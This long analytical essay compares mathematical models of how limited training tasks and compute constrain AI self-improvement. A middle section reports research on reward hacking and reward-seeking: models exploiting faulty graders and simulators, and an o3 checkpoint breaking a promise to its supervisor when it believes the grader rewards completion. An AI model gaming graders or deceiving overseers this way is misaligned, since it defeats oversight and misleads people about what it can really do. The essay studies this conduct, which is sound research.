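The equations so far treat the suite score as a measure of real capability. This assumption fails if graders reward the wrong behavior, or if the skills the system learns from sound tasks are of little use outside the suite.

### Glitches and wrong answer keys

The 2024 commenter expected improvement to turn negative once an AI starts learning simulator glitches or wrong exam answers, though the equations do not include this effect. The comment compares such an AI to someone playing a simulation game about a real process. The player gets better until the winning strategies rely on glitches in the game engine and would be impossible in reality.

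Under GRPO, a wrong answer key may do no harm for a long time. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 14 but the key gives 12. A model that always answers 14 fails every attempt, so the task has no effect. But if one attempt reaches 12 by mistake, it gets a large positive advantage, and training makes the mistaken reasoning more likely. The next group of attempts is more likely to contain a 12, so the error can spread.

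As a remedy, the commenter proposed that the neural simulator output a confidence level with each prediction. When confidence is low, the training algorithm would lower the learning rate, which sets how much each result changes the model. While a robot is working, the system would also compare the simulator's predictions with camera footage and call a human supervisor if the errors build up.

Hobson replied that a neural network can be "confidently wrong". A change to an image too small for people to notice can make a classifier misidentify it with high confidence. Training an AI against a simulator may amount to a search for such errors, because the AI gets rewarded whenever the simulator wrongly predicts that its action will succeed.

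A simulator's predictions can also be confident and correct but leave out what matters. Hobson imagined a simulator that predicts camera images, and a plan that starts by putting buckets over all the cameras. From then on, the simulator can correctly predict images of the inside of a bucket, which reveal nothing about the rest of the plan. In another of his examples, a robot has to move a box across a room and does it by setting off a nearby explosive. The remains of the box end up mostly in the right place, and the grader doesn't check whether the box is intact.

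The commenter answered that the robot would learn mainly by imitating people and reinforcement learning would change its behavior only slightly. It would therefore use explosives, the commenter argued, only if a person would have or if the simulation rewarded doing so. Hobson accepted that this gives "a fair bit of safety" but thought such an AI would be only about as smart as people. This matters a lot for a growth model because, if he is right, imitation would limit the AI to roughly human ability.

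*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for doubt about the reward by replacing the single reward function with a distribution over possible ones, and trains the model to produce a varied set of answers. The paper's aim is variety, but the method also avoids relying on one imperfect reward. Like the confidence figure, the distribution will not account for a fault that nobody suspected.

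### A score that rises while capability falls

To add faulty tasks to the growth model, let ε be the share of the suite that is faulty. Let y be the share of the sound tasks that the system has solved, and z the share of the faulty ones that it passes by exploiting the fault. Then

suite score = (1 − ε)·y + ε·z,

g = S·(y − c·z),

where g is now the system's capability on real work outside the suite, and c is the share of the ceiling that it loses once it exploits every fault. If y and z both follow logistic curves with the same rate r, then

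dg/dt = r·S·[y(1 − y) − c·z(1 − z)].

Without the last term, which is the error term, this is the original equation with y = g/S. The suite score can never fall, because y and z both keep rising, but g falls whenever the error term is larger than the term before it. This tends to happen late, when little is left to learn from the sound tasks and the exploits are still spreading.

The table shows an invented example with S = 100, r = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.3. The system starts with 1% of the sound tasks solved and exploits 0.01% of the faulty ones.

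| Year | Sound tasks solved | Faulty tasks exploited | Suite score | Real capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1% | 54% | 60 |
| 7 | 92% | 10% | 84% | 89 |
| 8 | 97% | 23% | 89% | 90 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 69% | 96% | 79 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 94% | 99% | 72 |
| 15 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 70 |

Between years 8 and 12, the score rises by 10 points while real capability falls by 18. A developer who watched only the score would see an ordinary S-curve and have no reason to stop in year 8.

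Lowering the learning rate on every task would only postpone the peak. Lowering it just on the faulty tasks works much better, if the simulator can identify them. At a tenth of the normal rate, the system would take 92 years instead of 9.2 to exploit half the faults. But Hobson's objection concerns the faults that the simulator misses. If it misses a third of them, and the damage is proportional to the number missed, real capability will have fallen to about 90 instead of 70 by year 15.

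The example assumes that the exploits harm only skills outside the suite. If they also made the system fail sound tasks, those tasks would provide a training signal again, and training on them would repair some of the damage. A faulty suite therefore does the most harm to skills it doesn't test.

### Learning to please the grader

Models find faults in their training tasks without anyone telling them to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including a misleading measure of success, a reward the model can tamper with and a task in which the model grades its own work. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes.

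A model could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any one exploit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

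The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, defines the "grader gap" as

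rate of f when the grader rewards f and the developer wants the opposite − rate of f when these are reversed,

where f is some behavior, such as breaking a promise. A model that ignores the grader's preferences would have no gap in the grader's favor.

Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of the same reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool.

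| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed would earn a reward. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied from test to test. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the choice was between two of those three, so training had not simply made it more responsive to authority in general.

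Learning to cheat on particular tasks may strengthen a general habit of cheating. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty tests had a grader gap of 86 points in a test of coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less. In the growth model, a general habit of cheating would raise c, because it would affect the system's behavior on work unrelated to the faulty tasks.

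The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 trained on different tasks, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is evidence that training on graded tasks doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

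### What more varied training favors

Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding many new kinds of task would be enough to remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on all of them. This differs from an exploit that works in one environment, which will usually fail in another.

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

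Suppose a developer splits a million training attempts evenly among its environments. With ten environments, the model has 100,000 attempts to practice a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, it has 1,000. In both cases, it can practice a habit that works everywhere in all million attempts, so adding environments increases the advantage of general habits over specialized tricks.

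In the post's toy model, the AI either reasons about its reward (reward-seeking) or learns each task directly. Reward-seeking becomes more likely as the number of environments grows, if it improves skill on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the direct skills do. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough different environments can make it dominant. A plot of the number of environments needed against the starting probability of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

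The post lists several unrealistic assumptions in its model, such as that learning to do a task directly never helps the AI do the same task while thinking about its reward. It proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the quantities themselves. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it across different training setups.

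Variety should also favor useful general skills, since the model practices them in every environment. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well and is unrelated to seeking reward. A developer who adds environments to raise the suite ceiling may therefore get a more capable model that is also more inclined to please graders.

### Adding transfer to the growth model

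Even a suite with perfect graders tests only some kinds of work. Let θ be the capability that the system gains in another field for each point it gains on the suite. If capability in both starts at 1, then

capability in the other field = 1 + θ·(g − 1),

where g again means capability on the suite. With S = 100, a system that has solved the whole suite reaches about 21 in a field where θ is 0.2 and about 120 in a field where θ is 1.2. Strong transfer can take the system past the suite's own ceiling, but it still stops improving when the suite runs out.

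One of these other fields is AI research itself, which determines how fast the system improves. If research skill depends on transfer from the suite, the growth equation becomes

dg/dt = r·[1 + θ·(g − 1)]·(1 − g/S).

| Transfer to AI research (θ) | Years to solve half the suite, with r = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 23 |
| 0 | 68 |

If skills do not transfer to AI research, the feedback disappears and the system learns more and more slowly. A suite of video games could therefore have a high ceiling and still produce very slow self-improvement. A suite of programming and AI research tasks might produce fast self-improvement but barely change capability in medicine or diplomacy.

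Cunningham and colleagues model the second possibility by dividing capability into two parts. "Narrow" capability helps to improve algorithms and so feeds back into AI progress. "Broad" capability raises economic output but does not feed back. Let E be the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic progress rises when algorithm quality rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if E is above 1. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is

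E + s > 1.

Here s describes whether better algorithms become more or less useful for broad capability as they improve. A 1% rise in algorithm quality raises broad capability by some percentage, and s is the percentage change in that number for each further 1% rise in algorithm quality. If E is 1.2 and s is −0.3, their sum is 0.9, so algorithms improve faster and faster while the growth of broad capability slows.

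Cunningham and colleagues think s could be negative if other fields lack the data that programming has. They find a narrow acceleration plausible partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks. But they call the clean division a strong simplification. An acceleration could cover everything easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to the rest of the economy.

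### Reed's case against transfer

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues without equations that s would be strongly negative. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated data center of AI researchers to keep improving at its own tests without becoming superintelligent in most other fields.

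Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practice and don't draw on a single general intelligence. He points to models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practice law and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes an engineer spending about a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Reed thinks that if training generalized well, this work would be unnecessary and AI companies would by now have published convincing evidence that it does.

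He then argues that for most jobs the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet has the code that programmers wrote, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Better learning algorithms would not supply the missing data.

Reed doubts that simulation could fill the gap either, because simulating a job requires already understanding it, and because some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows which product customers will prefer until they can buy it. He applies the same reasoning to the hope that AI could invent an algorithm for learning quickly on the job, since the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which algorithm was best.

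Reed's main evidence that scores mislead comes from SWE-bench, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. This shows that the scores are too high, but not that they have stopped tracking real skill. If maintainers would still accept about half of the passing repairs as scores rose, real performance would be rising at the same proportional rate. The evidence would support Reed's conclusion only if the share that maintainers would accept fell as the models improved.

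### Evidence of transfer

Some of the experiments described earlier do show transfer between subjects. Training on programming tasks made Zhao and colleagues' model better at mathematics, and training on mathematics helped Cheng and colleagues' model with a planning task.

These results contradict a strict reading of Reed's claim that AI systems learn only what they practice. But programming, mathematics and planning puzzles have a lot in common, including clear answers that software can check. None of the experiments tested whether training on these subjects helps with negotiating a contract or designing a drone, which are the cases Reed cares about. θ could be well above zero between similar subjects and still be near zero elsewhere.

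The tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured may be the best evidence of transfer to a different kind of situation. The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, but it also changed how the model weighed a promise against a reward. This was the transfer of a disposition rather than a skill, and the developers did not want that disposition.

In the 2023 discussion of the AGI gym, the LessWrong reader argued that an AI would not become usefully skilled at deception, because no automatically graded benchmark for deception exists. The promise test shows that a model can become more willing to act dishonestly without a training task devoted to dishonesty, so the tasks in a suite don't reliably indicate everything a model will learn from it. The test doesn't show that o3 was good at deceiving people.

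### Learning after the errors are gone

Demski had another objection to the idea that learning stops once a system has solved its tasks. In some experiments, a neural network keeps improving on new examples long after its error on the training examples has reached zero. Researchers call this "grokking".

A network can keep learning after its error reaches zero because training often minimizes more than the error. Developers commonly add a regularization penalty that favors simpler solutions, for example by penalizing large weights. A network may first memorize the training answers, which removes the error but requires a complicated solution. The penalty still pushes it toward a simpler one, which is more likely to work on new examples. Demski concluded that training ends only when the error and the penalty together are as low as they can be.

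In the growth model, grokking raises θ but not S, because it adds no tasks. Suppose a system has solved its suite and has a capability of 60 in some other field, but the simplest solution to the same tasks would give it 80. If training closes 10% of the remaining gap each year, capability in that field reaches 70 after about seven years and then approaches 80. The suite score stays at 100% throughout, so S no longer marks the point where all learning ends.

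The LessWrong reader replied that this moves the limit without removing it, and that real training runs stop well short of it. Demski agreed that some limit remains, and thought that training to the limit might be a poor use of compute, because more data and a larger network could bring the same improvement with less compute.

It is also unclear how much grokking helps in reinforcement learning. When every attempt at a task passes, GRPO gets no signal from the scores, so only penalties can change the model further. Some versions of GRPO penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, which pulls it back toward its earlier behavior. That behavior may not be any simpler or more general.

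## How do economic growth models treat the same limit?

Economic models of AI research usually don't include a task suite. In these models, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find, and the main question is whether AI researchers can more than offset this. A shortage of training tasks can still affect such a model, but only through variables that represent it under other names.

### Ideas that get harder to find

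Most of these models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1 − β),

where A is algorithm quality and L is the amount of research labor. As before, the exponent λ is at most 1 because of duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, A grows exponentially as long as labor stays constant. If β is 0.5, algorithms that are four times as good only double the yearly gain.

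If labor stays at 1, A starts at 1 and β is 0.5, then A equals (1 + t/2)² after t years. Capability followed the same curve on a suite with a long tail of hard tasks, because the two equations are the same, with β in place of the tail exponent α.

If labor instead grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as labor. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily.

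AI could supply this effort. If AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the efficiency of their algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. L is then proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Economists can estimate it from history because, on a steady path, it equals the growth rate of algorithm quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for an intelligence explosion as whether algorithms have improved faster than the inputs that produced them.

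Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this version, so the amount of AI labor explodes. The AIs become more numerous but needn't become more intelligent. A task suite limits what each AI can learn, so it wouldn't directly limit this kind of growth.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues include both effects by using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their baseline model has three that matter here:

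- a is the direct effect of algorithm quality on the pace of further progress, which is 1 − β in the Jones model.
- b is the effect of AI capability on that pace.
- c is the effect of algorithm quality on capability.

If algorithm quality rises by 1%, the pace of progress, dA/dt, rises by a percent directly. Capability also rises by c percent, which raises the pace by another b·c percent. The total, a + b·c, is the E of the earlier condition for broad capability. The proportional growth rate is (dA/dt)/A, and dividing by the larger A takes away 1%, so the growth rate changes by E − 1 percent. Growth therefore accelerates by itself if

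a + b·c > 1.

With a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and growth fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates, even without extra people or chips. With longer loops, each term in the sum is still the product of the elasticities along one loop.

These elasticities can change as AI improves, so an acceleration may be only a "growth spurt". Suppose a computation has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Some algorithms also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

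### Data, and a ceiling on capability

In the model, capability depends on data as well as algorithms and training compute. The condition for acceleration stays the same, but a shortage of data can lower c because better algorithms then add less to capability.

Cunningham and colleagues list the shortage among the best arguments against acceleration, citing Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", but they do not model it. They think data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand than pretraining text, because people are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments and AI could help design them. They also cite an opposing argument that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from existing data.

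A simple formula shows what a ceiling does. Suppose, as an illustration, that capability is

g = S·A / (S + A),

so that it rises with algorithm quality but never exceeds S. Then c = 1 − g/S, which is the unsolved share U from the task-limited model. With S = 100, improving the algorithms from 1,000 to 10,000 raises capability only from 91 to 99. By then c is about 0.01, and the loop through capability has almost disappeared.

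Algorithms can keep improving after capability has stopped at S. If a is 0.5, algorithm quality then grows roughly as the square of time, and the developer needs less and less compute for the same capability. Algorithmic progress could even accelerate if cheaper AI labor speeds up research enough, because that loop needs more copies of the AI, not more capable ones. Ord makes the related point that, with current training environments, even systems with unlimited effective compute might fail in fields that lack a clean way to rate the output.

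Some evidence suggests that adding more AI labor of the same quality helps only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

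*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick all the low-hanging apples. A forum post on the same model, *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, estimates that, as of March 2026, agents contribute about a month of professional work on a given problem before they need a stronger AI model or better software around it.

Money can also feed back into AI progress. If more capable AI earns more, developers can buy more chips and data, which raise capability again. This loop adds another term to the condition,

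(effect of capability on income) × (effect of compute on capability + effect of data on capability).

With elasticities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the term is 0.45. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies such loops across the whole economy. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

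This term assumes that 1% more income buys 1% more new data. That is doubtful for training tasks, because harder tasks cost more to write and each extra robot encounters fewer new situations than the last. More spending would therefore probably raise the suite ceiling more slowly than the term implies.

### Fifteen percent per point

To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

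(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithm quality and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, for the last quantity. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds as much.

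With a return of 1, research effort has to double for algorithm quality to double again. Those 4.5 points must therefore make AI useful enough to double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of how much each point helps engineers is much rougher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. This is probably too high because it relies on the engineers' own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration over this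 period, but was getting stronger.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse this conclusion. One cited estimate is that the efficiency of the whole AI development process improves tenfold per year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would be about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Productivity growth may also have risen recently, which the average over 16 points would not show. If the second of the two productivity doublings came within the last four points, productivity rose by about 19% with each of those points.

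Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

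The figure of 4.5 points per doubling also depends on the supply of tasks, because developers were adding training environments as well as compute during the period it covers. If they had kept the same suite throughout, more compute and better algorithms might have added fewer points, which would raise the 15% threshold.

### The elasticity of the task-limited model

The same test applies to the simplest task-limited model, dg/dt = r·g·(1 − g/S). The factor g contributes an elasticity of 1. The factor 1 − g/S falls as g rises and contributes −g/(S − g). The elasticity of dg/dt to g is therefore

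1 − g/(S − g).

The elasticity falls below 1 as soon as the system has solved any task in the suite, so this model never produces self-sustaining acceleration. If feedback is stronger and dg/dt is proportional to g^p(S − g), the elasticity is p − g/(S − g), which can start above 1.

| Share of suite solved | Elasticity with p = 1 | Elasticity with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 1.89 |
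| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 67% | −1 | 0 |
| 90% | −8 | −7 |

With p = 2, growth accelerates until the system has solved half the suite. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 100, the system reached that point after 1.03 years and a capability of 99 about three weeks later. An economist who measured the elasticity when the system had solved 10% of the suite would have found 1.89, far above the threshold, less than two months before the acceleration ended.

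Ord's general explanation for such failures is that an elasticity describes growth at one level of capability, but whether growth continues to infinity depends on every level above it. He treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes.

If an AI writes its own tasks, the suite ceiling S becomes a second growing quantity. For two quantities that feed each other, Cunningham and colleagues subtract each one's own elasticity from 1 and multiply the two gaps. Growth accelerates if this product is smaller than the product of the two cross-effects. Capability's gap is g/(S − g), and the ceiling's is 1. Raising S by 1% speeds up learning by g/(S − g) percent, and raising g by 1% speeds up task writing by γ percent. The condition is

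g/(S − g) < γ · g/(S − g),

or simply γ > 1. The coupled equations gave the same threshold, with an acceleration that fades as the growth rate approaches r. An economic model can thus include a task suite, provided that it counts tasks as a separate stock with its own equation.

### Limits on how good software can get

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, puts a ceiling on software itself. The model starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed. The time software takes to double changes from one doubling to the next:

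next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(m·(1/ρ − 1)).

Here ρ is the return to research and m, about 0.3, measures how much extra AI researchers speed up progress. Doubling times get shorter only while ρ is above 1. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from ρ at each doubling, chosen so that ρ reaches zero when software hits its "effective limits" and can't improve further.

Their median estimate for ρ at the start is 1.2. ρ falls to 1 once software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting level and the limits, and progress slows from then on. With their median values, software first doubles in about 11 days, and each later doubling takes at most about 3% less time than the one before. The pace peaks less than a third above its starting level. Most of the speedup comes from the initial jump, which they put at eight times the pace of recent progress.

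They estimate that training could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching the limits. They get this range by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how much better an AI could learn. Some of the improvement over human learning would come from better data. For example, people spend little of their lives on relevant material, and that material could be much clearer. The simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

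Davidson and Houlden count training data as software, but they acknowledge that their model doesn't describe how AIs would make it. The effective limits depend on the best possible data, while the suite ceiling S depends on the tasks a developer actually has, so an AI could run out of useful tasks when its software is still a factor of a billion from these limits. Davidson and Houlden also say that ρ might not fall steadily. Returns might drop early, or not until software is within a factor of ten of the limits. The second case resembles the band version of U, in which growth ends with little warning.

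### How long each round takes

Ord calls the length of each round of improvement the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity by a fixed date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's doublings meet the first condition because each takes half as long as the one before. If the rounds instead last one year, then half a year, then a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and the first condition fails however large the gains are. When the first condition holds, even gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on are enough, because their sum eventually passes any level.

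A minimum generation time breaks the first condition, and a fixed task suite breaks the second because total gains can't exceed the distance to S. Either one prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time. With a minimum generation time, capability can still rise forever, but with a fixed suite it levels off even if the rounds become instantaneous.

Ord considers it plausible that both kinds of limit will apply, one after the other. Growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI shortened the rounds. It would settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally bend into an S-curve. He models that last phase with dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, the task-limited equation with K in place of S. Running out of unsolved tasks is one possible cause of the bend, and others are limits on chips, neural networks and intelligence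 itself. He suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks.

### A frontier that hardens

The closest of these models to the task-limited one comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Let x be capability and X the frontier, the most that the current research methods can reach. Then

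dx/dt = r · (1 − x/X)^n · e^Φ.

The exponent n sets how quickly progress gets harder near the frontier. When n = 1, the middle factor is the unsolved share U. The term e^Φ is the feedback from AI to research. It depends on capability at an earlier time because an improvement must go through testing, training and release before it helps with the next one.

Burtsev calls the relative loss of productivity with each further unit of capability "hardening", and it equals n/(X − x). Let v be the proportional gain in research productivity from a unit of capability, counting only what survives the development process. Their ratio is

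R = v·(X − x)/n.

A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect dies out if R is below 1. As x approaches X, R falls to zero, so any period of self-amplification ends. Because of the delay, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however many chips or researchers the developer adds.

Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios in which X = 1, human-level AI arrives at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. Without feedback, human-level AI takes 24 years and superintelligence takes 96. The strongest feedback shortens these times to 4.5 and 4.95 years. The 24-year figure roughly matches expert surveys, but no data support the feedback strengths, so the scenarios illustrate what feedback could do rather than forecast dates. The frontier is the same in every scenario, but a new architecture or training method could move it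 outward and start another period of rapid growth, much as a batch of harder tasks would raise S.

For the logistic equation, if we use g itself as the scale, the ratio R is (S − g)/g, the number of unsolved tasks divided by the number of solved ones. The system then counts as self-amplifying until it has solved half the suite, although by the elasticity test it never accelerates. In the first half of the curve, the yearly gain in points rises, which puts R above 1, while the percentage growth rate falls, which keeps the elasticity below 1. The two tests agree if x is the logarithm of g. Burtsev defines x as the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, so anyone comparing the two models has to check the scale first.

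### The tasks an AI performs

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes tasks explicitly, but they are the tasks that make up AI research. Humans can do all of them and AI can do some. Capability is the share that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of this work each unit of compute produces. Both improve with the general level of AI technology, A:

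share only humans can do = A^(−μ),

output per unit of compute ∝ A^η.

The tasks complement each other, so extra output on one can't fully replace another. An explosion with fixed compute and staff requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β,

where λ and β have the same meaning as in the Jones model and σ is how easily one research task can substitute for another.

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the remaining human tasks would limit the increase in research output to about 370-fold, even with unlimited AI labor. But if the company's chips can only do the work of ten times its human staff, output can rise at most 11-fold. Better capability would raise the 370-fold limit and better efficiency the 11-fold limit, so neither can replace the other for long.

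To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time a human needs for each task. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. The human-only share of the work is then proportional to

(time horizon)^(−k).

He estimates k = 1.31 from 96 of METR's test tasks, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Dividing the growth of each kind of progress by the growth of research inputs gives a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which both exceed the required threshold of 1.

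When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both did so in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about it mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and it treats an AI with better research judgment than any person as only more efficient.

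The same Pareto formula described the unsolved share of a long-tailed training suite, but here it has the opposite effect on growth. Research speeds up as an AI learns to do more of the research tasks that people would otherwise have to do, while training slows down as it masters more training tasks, because fewer are left to learn from. With a tail exponent of 1.31, Tadepalli's capability condition holds comfortably, but in a training suite with the same exponent, the length of task the AI can do would grow by less each year from the start.

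Some research tasks can also be training tasks. An AI company can turn a research problem, such as speeding up a piece of code, into a training environment if software can score the result. Choosing a research direction is also a research task, but it might take months to learn whether the choice was good. The company could therefore run out of training tasks it can grade while people still do an important part of the research.

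Tadepalli's model has no training suite, so the time horizon keeps growing as long as A does. He relies on an estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues that better software caused 46% of the horizon's recent growth. A shortage of training tasks would have to cut that software-driven growth by about 71% before the capability return fell below 1. A fixed suite would eventually cause a cut that large, though a temporary shortage might not.

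### What one parameter leaves out

A shortage of training tasks would affect each of these models in a different place.

| Model | Equation or condition | What limits growth | Effect of a task shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-limited | dg/dt = r·g·(1 − g/S) | capability stops at S | U falls |
| Forethought | doubling time changes by 2^(m(1/ρ − 1)) | ρ falls to zero at the effective limits | ρ falls sooner |
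| Ord | finite total time and unlimited total gains | shortest possible round, then a ceiling | gains per round shrink |
| Burtsev | R = v·(X − x)/n above 1 | hardening near X, and delay | X stops moving outward |
| Tadepalli | λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β | the slower of efficiency and capability | μ falls |

The Jones model can represent the limit on training tasks only through β. This is a practical advantage, because economists can estimate the return to research from past growth, while no one outside an AI company can measure S. The economic models also include researchers, who might find ways to learn more from each task, a possibility the task-limited equation leaves out.

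But one cannot tell from β whether a suite is running out or people are constantly extending it. In the earlier case, the ceiling and capability both grow by 40% a year, and the system always solves 60% of the suite. An economist who saw this steady growth, with labor and compute constant, would conclude that ideas were not getting harder to find and that growth would continue. But if people stopped adding tasks, capability could rise by only two thirds before it reached the ceiling. If the AI learned to write tasks faster than people do, growth would speed up, which the economist's estimate would not predict either.

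A constant β also makes every slowdown gradual. More labor always helps in the Jones model, even if it helps less and less. In a task-limited system at its ceiling, only new tasks help, so a developer relying on the Jones model might spend money on chips when it needs new tasks.

Including data as a separate input doesn't necessarily fix this. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, make each gain in capability proportional to

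compute^α · data^β · efficiency^γ,

where the exponents are unrelated to those above. Their condition for runaway growth is α + γ > 1, which doesn't involve data at all. With this formula, a fixed stock of data slows every step by the same factor and never runs out. A training suite differs because its value depends on the system that trains on it.

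## How can one tell whether tasks or compute is the limit now?

An AI developer that wants faster progress can buy more chips or more tasks. Progress is task-limited if it responds mainly to more tasks, and compute-limited if it responds mainly to more compute. The simplified model has no sharp border between the two, but we can use it to work out which input helps more at a given moment.

Suppose training compute C enters the improvement rate as C^λ, so that dg/dt is proportional to C^λ·g·(1 − g/S). For a system with capability g, 1% more compute speeds up improvement by λ percent, while a 1% higher suite ceiling S speeds it up by g/(S − g) percent. Raising the ceiling therefore helps more than adding compute once

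g/S > λ/(1 + λ).

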